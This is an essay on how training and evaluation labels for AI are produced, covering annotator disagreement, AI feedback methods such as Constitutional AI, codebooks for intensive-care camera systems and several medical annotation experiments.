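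Annotators' backgrounds affected how they rated comments containing certain words. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones', and women appeared to give higher toxicity ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution. But these patterns were not very stable. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of one large dataset into two similar halves, only about half the effects appeared in both.

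Other recent work also finds that annotators' demographics have small effects. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025), demographics accounted for about 8% of the variation in judgements of whether tweets were sexist, and the content of the tweet mattered far more. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, annotators further to the political right were more likely to label a post as hate speech, but the correlation was only about 0.14, or 2% of the variation. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that demographics do not consistently explain the labels for less charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings.

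Demographic traits therefore don't reliably predict how a particular person will label a typical item, though they can matter for material aimed at a particular group. Hiring a better mix of nationalities would have solved only part of InstructGPT's problem, because with 40 people, and usually only one of them producing each ranking, personal taste could matter as much as nationality.

### What to do with disagreement

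In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers and argue that settling annotators' disagreements by majority vote destroys information about how people see the world. They add that some agreement is false, because workers who fear losing pay guess what the client wants. They want dataset builders to keep the full distribution of labels, ask annotators for their reasons and seek out people with experience of the subject.

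*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It argues that annotation is a kind of measurement, so a team should define the concept, turn the definition into instructions and then test the labels. One test is whether the same person gives the same label again later. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported checking this. Other tests check whether the scheme covers the whole concept and whether the labels capture something irrelevant. Other researchers could predict which annotator had written an example in some datasets meant to test language understanding, which suggests that the data also reflected annotators' personal habits.

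The papers have a lot in common. Both reject agreement as proof of quality, and both object to clients who punish workers for disagreeing. Harvey and colleagues add a useful list of reasons why a label may be wrong or disputed:

- The annotator did not follow the instructions.
- The instructions were unclear.
- The item did not contain the answer.
- The answer depended on the annotator's values.
- The task needed a different kind of annotator.

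When raters split seven to three, neither the majority result nor a record of the votes alone shows whether the three were careless or offended.

The conflict is over answers that depend on values. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions and a refined scheme, as they do for unclear instructions. Munir and colleagues believe the correct label for subjects such as toxicity, safety and identity is the whole distribution of people's views.

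On many tasks this makes little difference. Neither paper gives a reason to preserve a mistaken reading of a road sign, and when physicians disagree about a scan, a later test may show who was right. Even for offensive speech, whether to keep disagreement depends largely on what the labels are for. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, separates guidelines that impose one interpretation from guidelines meant to capture a range of opinion. One label is enough for a moderator checking whether a post contains a word from a banned list. But training annotators to agree would ruin a researcher's measurement of how many people find a joke offensive, and Harvey and colleagues' own principles would favour keeping every answer in that case.

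The papers conflict on tasks where one decision has to cover everybody but people dispute the concept behind it. Examples include whether a hateful post stays online, whether a chatbot should refuse a request, and which of two answers about abortion is better. Harvey and colleagues would define "harmful" and check that annotators apply the definition, but Munir and colleagues would see choosing that definition as already deciding whose harm counts.

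Munir and colleagues are right that such a definition is not neutral, but keeping the distribution only postpones the choice, because a chatbot has to give some answer. They cite an experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about toxicity. That is a lot for the people affected, although most decisions stayed the same. Their claim that majority voting typically produces a Western, White, male view is stronger than the evidence on annotators' backgrounds supports.

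Ali and colleagues ran the most direct test of keeping raters' disagreements in the training data. Using the ratings from their study, they found that models trained on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than models trained on majority votes. However, each answer had about three ratings on average, so the full set was probably about three times as large as the majority set, which may explain some of the gain. Lower toxicity also does not mean that the model represents minority views better.

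For disputed concepts, the best approach is probably to let affected people argue about the definition, as the feminicide project did, and then test the labels as Harvey and colleagues recommend. In any case, dataset builders should keep the individual labels and calculate any majority from them, because nobody can recover the individual labels from the majority alone.

### Written principles and AI feedback

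Developers can also get labels from a model instead of people. In December 2022 researchers at Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI, which starts from a short list of written principles. A model answers a provocative prompt, criticises its own answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. After the researchers train the model on the rewritten answers, it produces pairs of answers, and another model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices replace the contractors' rankings, and the remaining steps resemble InstructGPT's.

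The method removed the need for people to compare harmful answers, but people still wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts. Anthropic also used 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were, and crowd workers compared the finished models. The model that wrote the criticisms had learned to be helpful from human ratings.

OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. A model receives the company's written safety rules and reasons about how they apply to a prompt, and a second model grades the result. This stage of safety training needs no human-written answers, which were the first thing InstructGPT's contractors produced. OpenAI's staff still have to write the rules and check whether the trained model follows them.

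Anthropic has also expanded its use of written principles. When it published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate training conversations, suitable answers and rankings of answers. But Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, says that outside workers choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. Companies also pay experts, including physicians, to write the scoring criteria that AI graders apply.

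AI feedback could spare some people the kind of reading that distressed the Sama team, but workers who try to provoke bad behaviour from a model still have to think up abusive requests and read the replies.

AI labels are a poor substitute for human ones when the aim is to learn what people think. When Mohammadi and colleagues told models to judge tweets as a person of a given age, gender and ethnicity would, the labels often came no closer to human ones and sometimes got worse. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which small changes to a prompt produced very different labels. Having people check the labels only partly solves this, since people often accept a model's suggestion when they would have chosen differently on their own.

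Replacing contractors with a model also gives more influence to whoever writes the principles. InstructGPT's researchers relied on 40 people who could misread an instruction, question it in the chat room or quietly apply their own standards. A model may also misread a principle, but it has no experience of its own that could lead it to question the principle. Anthropic's researchers admitted in 2022 that they had chosen their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and wanted a wider group to help revise them. In 2023 the company asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft a constitution.

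Kirk and colleagues had their 1,500 participants write instructions for an ideal AI model. Common themes were factual accuracy, professionalism, a human manner and avoiding harm. Participants also rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little disagreement. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, and opinions varied widely. A public vote could therefore settle some principles easily, but probably not the ones InstructGPT's contractors found hardest to apply.

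## Cameras in intensive care: how clinicians and engineers chose the categories

InstructGPT's contractors often judged matters on which reasonable people differ. Medical annotators are specialists who answer mostly factual questions, but somebody still has to choose those questions. *Constructing a Classification Scheme* (Valentine, Bohn and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-year study of how medical and AI researchers wrote a codebook for a computer vision system in a hospital's intensive care unit (ICU).

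The team set out to classify complex clinical activities, but gradually settled for identifying physical objects and simpler activities. Valentine and colleagues trace this change to decisions the team made long before annotators began labelling. Annotators can apply only the labels on the list, so even careful annotators could not restore an activity the team had left out.

### From clinical activities to visible objects

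The team had to decide what data to collect, which activities anyone could detect in it, which classes to include, and what rules to use for assigning items to classes. Each decision limits the later ones. If a hospital does not allow sound recording, for example, annotators cannot tell what people are saying, so they have to label "explaining treatment to a relative" as "two people standing by the bed".

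An earlier, separate project at LDS Hospital in Utah shows how one category, mobilisation, went from a clinical aim to a finished label. According to *A computer vision system for deep learning-based detection of patient mobilization activities* (2019), getting ICU patients moving early and often substantially lowers their risk of lasting impairment. The researchers wanted software to detect when patients were mobilised.

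The clinicians and engineers first had to choose a camera. MIT Technology Review's *A new study shows what it might take to make AI useful* reports that, after talking to nurses and other staff, they chose depth sensors to protect people's privacy. A depth sensor records how far away things are, so people appear as silhouettes. This ruled out any category that depends on a facial expression or the writing on a drip bag.

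The researchers then defined mobilisation as moving a patient into or out of a bed or a chair. They collected 563 examples and used about two-thirds of them for training. The definition excludes leg exercises in bed and walks down the corridor, which a physiotherapist might also count. It also gives the same label to a patient who stands up almost unaided and one whom three nurses lift, though the software separately estimated how many staff took part. Even this simple definition needs extra rules in the codebook, such as whether a patient who stands for ten seconds and sits back down on the bed has left it.

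Narrowing mobilisation to what a camera can record worked fairly well, because getting out of bed is easy to see and matters in its own right. Weaning a patient off a ventilator would be much harder to capture, because a camera could record the ventilator but very little of the reasoning clinicians use to judge whether weaning has begun. *Capturing Requirements for a Data Annotation Tool for Intensive Care* (2023) describes a 45-minute workshop in which seven ICU clinicians marked periods of weaning on printed patient data. They repeatedly examined the data, added labels and refined them. A single label in intensive care can require several measurements, the patient's history and laboratory results.

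Newer systems recognise more. Dai's *Reliable Ambient Intelligence Through Large Language Models* describes one that identifies 40 clinical activities, 55 kinds of object and three kinds of personnel from ordinary colour video. Its developers had more than 140,000 hours of video and about 350,000 labelled frames, an average of about 2.5 frames per hour. The system still missed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the objects and activities.

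Simpler categories can also make a system look better than it is. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged these into five types, accuracy rose to 92%. Some of that gain is automatic, because confusing two similar types no longer counts as an error once they are merged. The five types are an improvement only if the people choosing a rover's landing site can do without the missing distinctions.

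For *More isn't always better* (2024), Olsen, Novikov and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians and managers in four American ICUs, two of which were due to get video monitoring. One physician said that neither machines nor charts capture the human side of the work, such as helping a family discuss the goals of care. Another, who looked after 12 to 14 complex patients, could not take in any more data. The researchers deliberately focused on complaints, so the interviews do not show how many clinicians would welcome the cameras. But software that detects a list of ICU objects could easily add to the data without helping with the work these physicians described. It would be more useful if it took over some of the charting.

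### Five pressures on a medical codebook

Other medical projects have run into similar limits. For *Ground Truth Or Dare*, Zając, Avlona and colleagues (2023) spent about 50 hours observing three European organisations and interviewed 46 clinicians, data scientists and designers. One organisation was building software to prioritise chest X-rays, another was a large company working on lung and pancreatic disease, and the third was a start-up that matched patients to clinical trials. The researchers identified five factors that influence a medical dataset before anyone labels it.

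Regulation affects what a project can collect. The X-ray project could obtain only the images and the radiologists' reports, and privacy concerns kept it from getting the links that put the images in chronological order. In a 2024 thesis, Zając proposed using AI to compare a patient's images over time, which a model could not learn to do from a dataset without those links. Privacy rules can also make fairness harder to check. A data scientist at the large company said they could not use some demographic data to test whether a product worked equally well for everyone.

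The context in which people create and use the data also matters. The X-ray team wanted to sell its software worldwide but based its first codebook on records from one northern European country. The codebook missed conditions relevant in an East African country where the team also hoped to use the software, and radiologists from that country helped revise it. But the team still had images from only one country and struggled to find enough examples of conditions that were common elsewhere.

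Commercial pressure limited the number of categories. Experienced radiologists are expensive, so the X-ray project capped the number of images they would label. With fewer images, rare conditions would have too few examples to be statistically useful. An engineer on the project said that a competitor had more than 100 radiologists label 800,000 images for 127 findings, with three radiologists reading each image. That is 2.4 million readings, which would take 40,000 hours at a minute each. The competitor also influenced the smaller project's codebook more directly, when the engineer asked why the project was not separating two findings that the competitor separated.

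Clinicians and engineers misunderstood each other because they had different expertise. Radiologists on the X-ray project suggested putting nodules and larger masses under one label, assuming that a programmer could separate them by size later, but the project's data did not allow this. At the large company, clinicians had to explain that detecting some cancers means looking at the bile ducts or nearby blood flow as well as the organ itself.

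Finally, labelling has practical limits. Some radiologists labelled X-rays on ordinary screens, where they could miss small changes, and marked findings with a touchpad. During one trial they reported too many abnormalities. They may have forgotten that the software had a "normal" button, but a senior radiologist thought they found problems because they expected a dataset full of them. Without this trial, the project could have trained its software to report disease in healthy lungs.

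Zając and colleagues acknowledge that the five factors overlap. Most of their evidence on expert knowledge and the practical limits comes from the X-ray project, where some of the researchers also designed the labelling software. They were therefore studying problems they had partly helped create, although this role also gave them an unusually close view of the meetings.

### A label that radiologists did not use

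In the X-ray project, a reasonable request for one label produced nearly meaningless data. The data scientists wanted software that could move urgent patients up the queue, so they asked radiologists to assign one of three values to a patient's "general state" based on a single chest X-ray.

Radiologists do not rate patients this way in their daily work. They also normally know something about the patient, but the project withheld this information to avoid biasing the labels. A senior radiologist compared the task to asking a surgeon to look at a patient's scars and name the operation.

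There was a good reason to withhold the information. If a radiologist labels a shadow "pneumonia" because the notes mention a fever, the label depends on something outside the image, and a model that receives only the image cannot learn the connection. Zając and colleagues present the policy as the data scientists' misunderstanding of medical practice, but the person they quote defending it appears in their list of participants as a senior radiologist. The policy makes sense for a finding such as fluid around the lungs, which is visible in the image, but much less sense for general state, which is a fact about the patient.

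The annotators had to improvise: one assumed the worst situation the image could represent, and another relied mostly on "gut feeling". The data scientists received labels in the format they had requested, but the same value could mean different things depending on who chose it. Software trained on these labels might move patients up the queue partly because one radiologist assumed the worst.

The team could have dropped the label. The best way to fix it would have been to replace it with a later patient outcome, such as admission to intensive care within a day, but the project had collected no outcomes because of the earlier limits on data collection.

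### What experts conclude and how they get there

Even when experts agree on a label, it records very little of their work. In *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg (2025) summarises a 2021 study by Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf of five machine learning tools that hospitals had not yet put into use. To find out why the tools performed worse than they had hoped, managers started with accuracy scores and eventually studied how their own experts dealt with uncertainty. The labels contained the experts' conclusions ("know-what") but not how they reached them ("know-how").

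A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow might find an older image, call the referring doctor or ask for another scan. The label records only "nodule" or "no nodule". A tool could match the labels very closely and still be a poor substitute for the radiologist, who knows when to look for more information. This matters less for a tool that only sorts scans by which a radiologist should read first.

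The people who build medical AI know that their labels are imperfect. Högberg interviewed 15 researchers and doctoral students in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, most of them computer scientists. The interviewees judged ground truth by the quality of the experts' decisions and also by its technical qualities, its timing and whether it came from people. A dataset could therefore follow accepted medical expertise and still seem inadequate to them.

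*Position*, which Högberg wrote with Johnson and Wagstaff, goes further and argues that every ground truth is a human construction. Somebody decides which sources to trust, how to interpret an observation, what values to record and who can confirm them. Even a direct measurement depends on which instrument people choose, where they put it and how often they take a reading. Högberg and colleagues want researchers to report these choices and say where a dataset is reliable, rather than present it as reliable in general.

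One of their examples is a well-known dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its builder took the labels from a field guide and, as a sensible precaution, counted mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. The dataset does not record which mushrooms these were, so later researchers have treated them as known to be poisonous.

The example supports a modest version of the argument better than a strong one. People chose the categories and decided what to do with the unknown cases, but there is still an objective truth about mushrooms, since a deadly one is deadly whatever its label. According to the paper's title, no ground truth is an objective truth, but its practical advice needs only the modest claim that builders make choices and that different choices produce different datasets.

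### How far a biopsy can settle the matter

Doctors can check some labels against test results. *Healthsheet* (2022), a questionnaire for documenting health datasets, separates "gold standard" labels, such as cancers confirmed by biopsy, from labels that people assign and labels that a program calculates from records. If a radiologist calls a lump harmless and the biopsy finds cancer, the radiologist was wrong. Where such results exist, dataset builders should generally prefer them to another expert's opinion.

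Many patients never have a biopsy, however, because doctors usually order one only when something looks suspicious. A tumour that the radiologist missed may therefore stay in the dataset as a healthy case. The Health Care Blog's *Separating the Art of Medicine from Artificial Intelligence* (2018) discusses a chest X-ray from a public dataset, labelled "nodule" and "pneumonia" from the original report. Doctors who saw the image online disagreed about it, though three findings, including a nodule, came up more often than others. The article's author had written a different report from everyone else's but was inclined to agree with those three. There was no follow-up scan, so nobody can find out who was right.

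The test may also need interpretation. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) concerns software that classifies cells in bone marrow samples to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Experts' readings of these samples vary more than in most areas of diagnostic pathology. Experiments have measured similar disagreement between hospital consultants.

Calculated labels have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the definition used. Acute kidney injury has several definitions, so the same blood tests could count as acute kidney injury in one dataset and not in another. Outcomes are harder to dispute, but they can mislead because they depend on treatment. A very sick patient who recovers because of quick treatment may appear in the data as a low-risk case.

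A biopsy can show whether a lump is malignant, but not whether a codebook should separate nodules from masses, or whether looking for them is the best use of the software. *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (2023), a study of chest X-ray software, therefore treats noise in the list of categories as a separate problem from noise in the labels.

In intensive care, how a label can be checked depends on its category. A pressure sensor in the mattress could confirm when a patient left the bed, but no instrument can confirm that a nurse reassured the patient's family, although the family could. Simple physical categories therefore tend to be the easiest to verify, which gives dataset builders another reason to prefer them.

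### The clinical work around the labels

*A Radiologist's Perspective of Medical Annotations for AI Programs* describes how clinicians select suitable images and decide which structures to mark, in addition to assigning labels. The radiologist has to keep the list of structures manageable while including things that the software might confuse with its target. For example, if the aim is to measure a fetus's abdomen, annotators may also have to mark the kidneys so that the model learns to tell them apart.

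Next, the radiologist tests the plan on a small sample and revises it with the engineers, often several times. If a project needs outside annotators, somebody has to write illustrated instructions for them, train them, check their work and train replacements when they leave. According to the article, a qualified physician should approve the final labels to meet the standards of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices.

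The work continues after the software is in use. *Invisible clinical labor driving the successful integration of AI in healthcare* (2022) describes a tool for identifying patients with advanced heart failure. To test it, a cardiologist in training first read notes from several record systems and labelled a set of patients. Once the tool was running, a nurse reviewed its list, decided who needed a specialist and recorded the correct label for each patient. The team used these labels to measure the tool's performance. If the nurse labelled only patients on the list, the team could identify false alarms but not the patients the tool had missed.

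The nurses also caught errors. The tool classified one patient as having the most advanced stage of heart failure after five hospital stays, but a nurse coordinator saw that the patient had been in hospital because of Covid and had recovered. Clinicians cannot always catch such mistakes. In another of the article's cases, incorrect antidepressant recommendations significantly affected the accuracy of clinicians' own treatment choices. Hospitals that rely on staff to catch errors give them a difficult extra task, which may take longer than deciding without the software.

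Hospitals rarely count this labour, probably because so much of it happens during ordinary care. The nurse who reviews the heart failure list is treating patients and producing data at the same time, and a timesheet is unlikely to separate the two. At Chandra, the Indian company, by contrast, managers timed every task but missed the help annotators gave each other. Regulatory paperwork documents the annotation plan and the annotators' training to show that the labels are sound, but it does not have to record how many clinical hours they took.

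Researchers have also paid more attention to how well medical software performs than to the staff who make it work. The developers of Sepsis Watch, a hospital AI system, reported that staff time was the largest resource needed to introduce it. A hospital that counts the time a tool saves, but not the time clinicians spend planning it, labelling its data and correcting it, will overestimate how much time it frees for patients.

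## Two experiments on who can label medical data

Clinicians' time is scarce and expensive, so people building medical datasets want to know which labels need a doctor. Two experiments bear on this question. In Glasgow, intensive care consultants judged how ill patients were, and often disagreed. In a German study, commercial annotators and crowd workers outlined surgical instruments, and many of them did it well. Neither study gave clinicians and non-clinicians the same task, which is the comparison dataset builders would find most useful.

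### Eleven consultants and sixty records

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 consultants at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow. Each consultant graded the same 60 patient records from A (stable, with little or no support) to E (extreme readings, probably with a lot of support). Each record covered one hour and contained six numbers: the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen the patient was breathing in, blood oxygen level, blood pressure and heart rate.

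Fleiss' kappa for the Glasgow data was only 0.383. One consultant, C8, gave the middle grade, C, to 22 of the 60 records and another, C2, gave it to two, so they must have disagreed about at least 20 records.

The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of models was 0.255, and the least similar pair agreed no more often than chance.

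The researchers scored the models by counting A as the right answer for a patient about to be discharged and E for one about to die. Fleiss' kappa was 0.174 among the discharged patients and 0.267 among those who died. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that experts agree more about impending death than about discharge. The same gap appeared with five hours of data per patient. However, the consultants had graded severity rather than predicted deaths or discharges, and some hardly used the grade E. C8 gave it to one record in 60, and the resulting model correctly classified 7 of the 1,300 deaths. Some patients also die after doctors have withdrawn treatment, so they may be receiving very little support in their last hour.

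The models were also very inaccurate. A program that always answered A would be right for half the Bern records. Only C2's model did better, at 50.1%, and the worst scored 14.8%.

Some of the disagreement between models must come from the small sample. C8's model had only one E to learn from. If C8 had called that patient a D, the model could never have predicted a death, even with the other 59 labels unchanged. One way to check the effect of sampling would be to train several models on different samples of one consultant's labels and measure how well they agree. If their kappa were also around 0.3, the 0.255 would be very weak evidence of differences between doctors. The researchers did not report such a test. They also had not measured how often a consultant would give the same record the same grade twice, though they plan to.

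The difference between C2 and C8 does not depend on any model, so it is better evidence that the consultants disagreed. But it may still exaggerate how much they disagree at work, where they usually look at how a patient has changed over the previous five to ten hours.

### Voting and discussion

Majority voting worked badly in Glasgow. A model trained on the majority grades of all 11 consultants was right for 25.4% of the Bern records, worse than six of the 11 models trained on a single consultant's grades.

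A majority vote is good at removing slips, because two people rarely make the same slip on the same record. It is less useful when people follow different rules. For example, C4's model relied mainly on noradrenaline to identify an A, while C2's relied on the oxygen the patient was breathing in. The majority grade can then follow one rule for one patient and another for the next, and a model is unlikely to learn the pattern from 60 examples.

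Sylolypavan and colleagues proposed selecting consultants before taking a majority vote. For each consultant, they trained a model on four-fifths of that person's labels, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every label. A high score meant that the labels were "learnable", presumably because the consultant had applied a fairly simple and consistent rule. Three consultants (C2, C4 and C8) scored about 0.7 or higher. A model trained on the majority vote of those three was right for 43.8% of the Bern records.

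The case for learnability is weak, although the improvement looks large. C4, the last consultant to qualify, was only three records ahead of the next in line (42 correct predictions out of 60, against 39). More importantly, the three chosen consultants gave many As, and the test rewarded models for predicting A. In a second test on 1,064 patients, the three-consultant model correctly identified 287 discharges, against 71 for the model based on all 11, but slightly fewer deaths (127 against 131).

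The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers stopped requiring such extreme answers. They averaged each patient's grades over five hours, then counted anything up to C as a prediction of discharge and D or above as a prediction of death. The three-consultant model was now right for 480 patients and the full vote for 473. C11's labels had been the least learnable but produced the best model, with 551 correct, while C8's had been the most learnable and produced the worst, with 452.

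Selecting learnable labels therefore seems to have helped mainly because it favoured consultants who often said A. It could also exclude good doctors. A doctor who weighs several measurements is harder to imitate than one who looks only at the noradrenaline dose, but may be a better judge of how ill the patient is.

The alternative to voting is adjudication, in which experts discuss their disagreements or a senior colleague decides. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* describes a typical recent version. Three retina specialists labelled each photograph of the eye independently, then saw one another's answers and reconsidered. A senior ophthalmologist settled any remaining disagreements.

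Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared voting with discussion. Two separate panels of three radiologists read about 1,100 chest X-rays. Each panel's members discussed their disagreements anonymously online, and the researchers measured how well the two panels' conclusions matched. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement.

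| Finding | Two individual readers | Panels: majority vote | Panels: positive if any reader saw it | Panels: after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

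Discussion helped a lot with fractures, because radiologists who had missed one usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. A majority vote would have discarded the correct answer when only one radiologist had seen the fracture. For nodules, discussion was slightly worse than voting. Radiologists could see the same faint spot and still disagree about whether it was real, because discussion did not make the image clearer.

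The best rule for combining experts' answers therefore depends on why they disagree, but no rule guarantees a reliable answer. In one case, the two panels discussed the same image of a possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions.

Many projects do not have enough readers for either method. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test software that reads eye images. Of these, 17% had one labeller, 26% had two, and 25% had three or more. The number was not stated for the rest.

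### Outlining surgical instruments

The German experiment tested how much the instructions matter. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) recruited 156 annotators from four annotation companies and 708 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk to outline the instruments in video frames from keyhole bowel surgery. The study's 14,040 images are 234 frames, each annotated 60 times. Four people from each of the five suppliers annotated every frame under each of three sets of instructions.

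The shortest instructions were 168 words and covered the most common situations. A 446-word version added counterexamples and unusual cases, such as on-screen text covering part of an instrument. The third version, at 961 words, added pictures. Each person saw only one version, and the researchers did not answer questions about the instructions.

To score an outline, the researchers compared it with a reference outline using the Dice similarity coefficient:

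$$\text{DSC} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of pixels inside the annotator's outline, $|B|$ is the number inside the reference outline, and $|A \cap B|$ is the number inside both. If the annotator marks 100 pixels, the reference has 140, and they share 90, the score is 180/240, or 0.75. The researchers counted a score of zero as a severe error. It usually means that the annotator missed an instrument completely or marked something else.

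The longer text made almost no difference. The typical supplier made 0.4% more severe errors with it than with the short version, and the median overlap did not change. Most of the annotators surveyed at five companies had expected detailed text to help.

All five suppliers made fewer severe errors when pictures were added to the long text, typically about a third fewer. Once someone had found an instrument, however, pictures did not significantly improve the outline. They mainly helped people recognise what to mark in difficult frames, where instruments crossed or the lighting was poor.

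The picture version also contained 515 more words than the long text, so the experiment did not test pictures alone. But the earlier addition of 278 words had brought no improvement, which makes the pictures the more likely cause. The companies also received the three versions in the same order, so supervisors might have learned something from the earlier rounds, although different people did the work each time.

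Company annotators did much better than crowd workers, even though the crowd workers needed at least 5,000 accepted tasks and a 98% approval rate to take part. With the short instructions, median overlap was 0.93 for the companies and 0.67 for the crowd workers. Over the whole experiment, a company annotator's odds of making a severe error were about 91% lower than a crowd worker's under the same conditions.

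Part of the gap may come from practice, because each company annotator labelled 72 images and each crowd worker only four. The two groups also used different software. An annotation company, understand.ai, provided the annotations and part of the funding, and Rädsch had worked there. None of this makes the result wrong, but a fairer comparison would have given both groups the same number of images.

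The result about pictures is probably the most useful for someone with a limited budget. A surgeon could spend an afternoon choosing good examples of difficult frames for hundreds of annotators to use. Annotators seem to want this kind of help. Among the 298 company annotators whose survey answers the researchers kept, poor instructions were the most common source of problems at work, ahead of poor concentration and poor images.

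### Where clinical skill matters

Neither experiment measured the value of clinical skill. The Glasgow study found low agreement among consultants, but it had no nurses, students or crowd workers, who might have disagreed even more. Its results therefore do not mean that anyone could do the job. The German study had no group of surgeons, and its task was to mark visible objects in a picture, so its results are not evidence that a crowd worker could decide whether the surgeon was operating safely.

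*Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a direct comparison. Two data scientists without medical training marked tubes on chest X-rays. Their labels matched an existing dataset very well for breathing tubes in the neck (a kappa of 0.91) and fairly well for chest drains (0.72). On another set of X-rays, separate groups of experts barely agreed about pneumonia, which doctors normally diagnose using more than an X-ray.

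The two data scientists were authors of the paper and had studied medical guides before they started, so a crowd worker paid by the task might do worse. Software had extracted about 90% of the existing tube labels from written reports, so most of this comparison was not with a doctor's reading of the image.

Some outlining is hard even for specialists, so it is too simple to say that anyone can outline and only judgment needs a doctor. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026), three senior retina specialists outlined signs of diabetic eye disease in 51 photographs. On average, only 16% of the area marked by either of two specialists was marked by both, and 38% of the lesions were marked by only one specialist. Some of the tiny spots marked as lesions turned out to be dust on the camera lens.

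Yet the same specialists agreed well when they graded the disease from the whole photograph. Nearly three-quarters of the photographs had the same grade, which makes agreement easier, but the contrast with their outlines is still striking. They were apparently skilled at judging the eye as a whole, and nobody had trained them to trace spots a few pixels wide.

A better test is whether instructions with a few examples are enough to settle the answer. They are enough for a surgical instrument or a chest drain, but not for a small red dot that might be a bleed or a swollen blood vessel. Two of the retina specialists reviewed such cases together and still could not agree. Doctors can tell a bleed from a swollen vessel with a different kind of scan that uses an injected dye, so for those labels the money would be better spent on the scan than on a third specialist.

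### Radiologists who check a machine's labels

By 2026, dataset builders could also have a language model propose the labels and pay clinicians to check them. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) did this for REVEAL-CXR, a set of 200 chest X-rays for testing AI models. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*.

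The team started with 13,735 X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o listed the abnormal findings in each report, and a smaller model matched them to 12 labels, such as "lung nodule" and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung). The team then selected 1,000 X-rays. Seventeen specialist radiologists from four countries saw the images and the proposed labels but not the original reports. Three of them checked each image and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree".

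In 619 of the 1,000 cases, at least two of the three radiologists did not fully agree with the labels. Some of these objections were probably minor, because the team counted "Agree Mostly" as disagreement after finding that the radiologists had not used the two options consistently.

The final 200 came only from the other 381 images, on which at least two radiologists had chosen "Agree All". The language models therefore proposed every set of labels in the benchmark, and most of the radiologists accepted each set unchanged. This is a sensible way to avoid wrong labels, but it also removes most of the cases in which the report was misleading or the image was ambiguous. Wei and colleagues write that difficult cases are valuable because they expose a model's limits. Their selection kept images that are difficult because they show rare or multiple findings, but discarded many on which the radiologists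 disagreed.

The reported agreement also overstates how well the radiologists agreed with one another. Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with the majority of the three and obtained a kappa of 0.622, but that majority included the radiologist's own vote. Three people choosing at random would each match the majority about 75% of the time, giving a kappa of about 0.5, because a person is outvoted only when both of the others disagree. A rough calculation suggests that 0.622 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.25 between one radiologist and another. Both figures measure agreement on whether to accept an entire list of labels, so the radiologists could still have agreed about most of the individual findings.

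Wei and colleagues believe that checking suggested labels is faster than labelling from scratch and should not reduce accuracy, since three radiologists verify each image. They did not test either claim by having radiologists label the same X-rays without suggestions. The second claim is more doubtful, because three radiologists who see the same suggestion may all make the same mistake.

### How far a suggestion sways the expert

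Wrong suggestions can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

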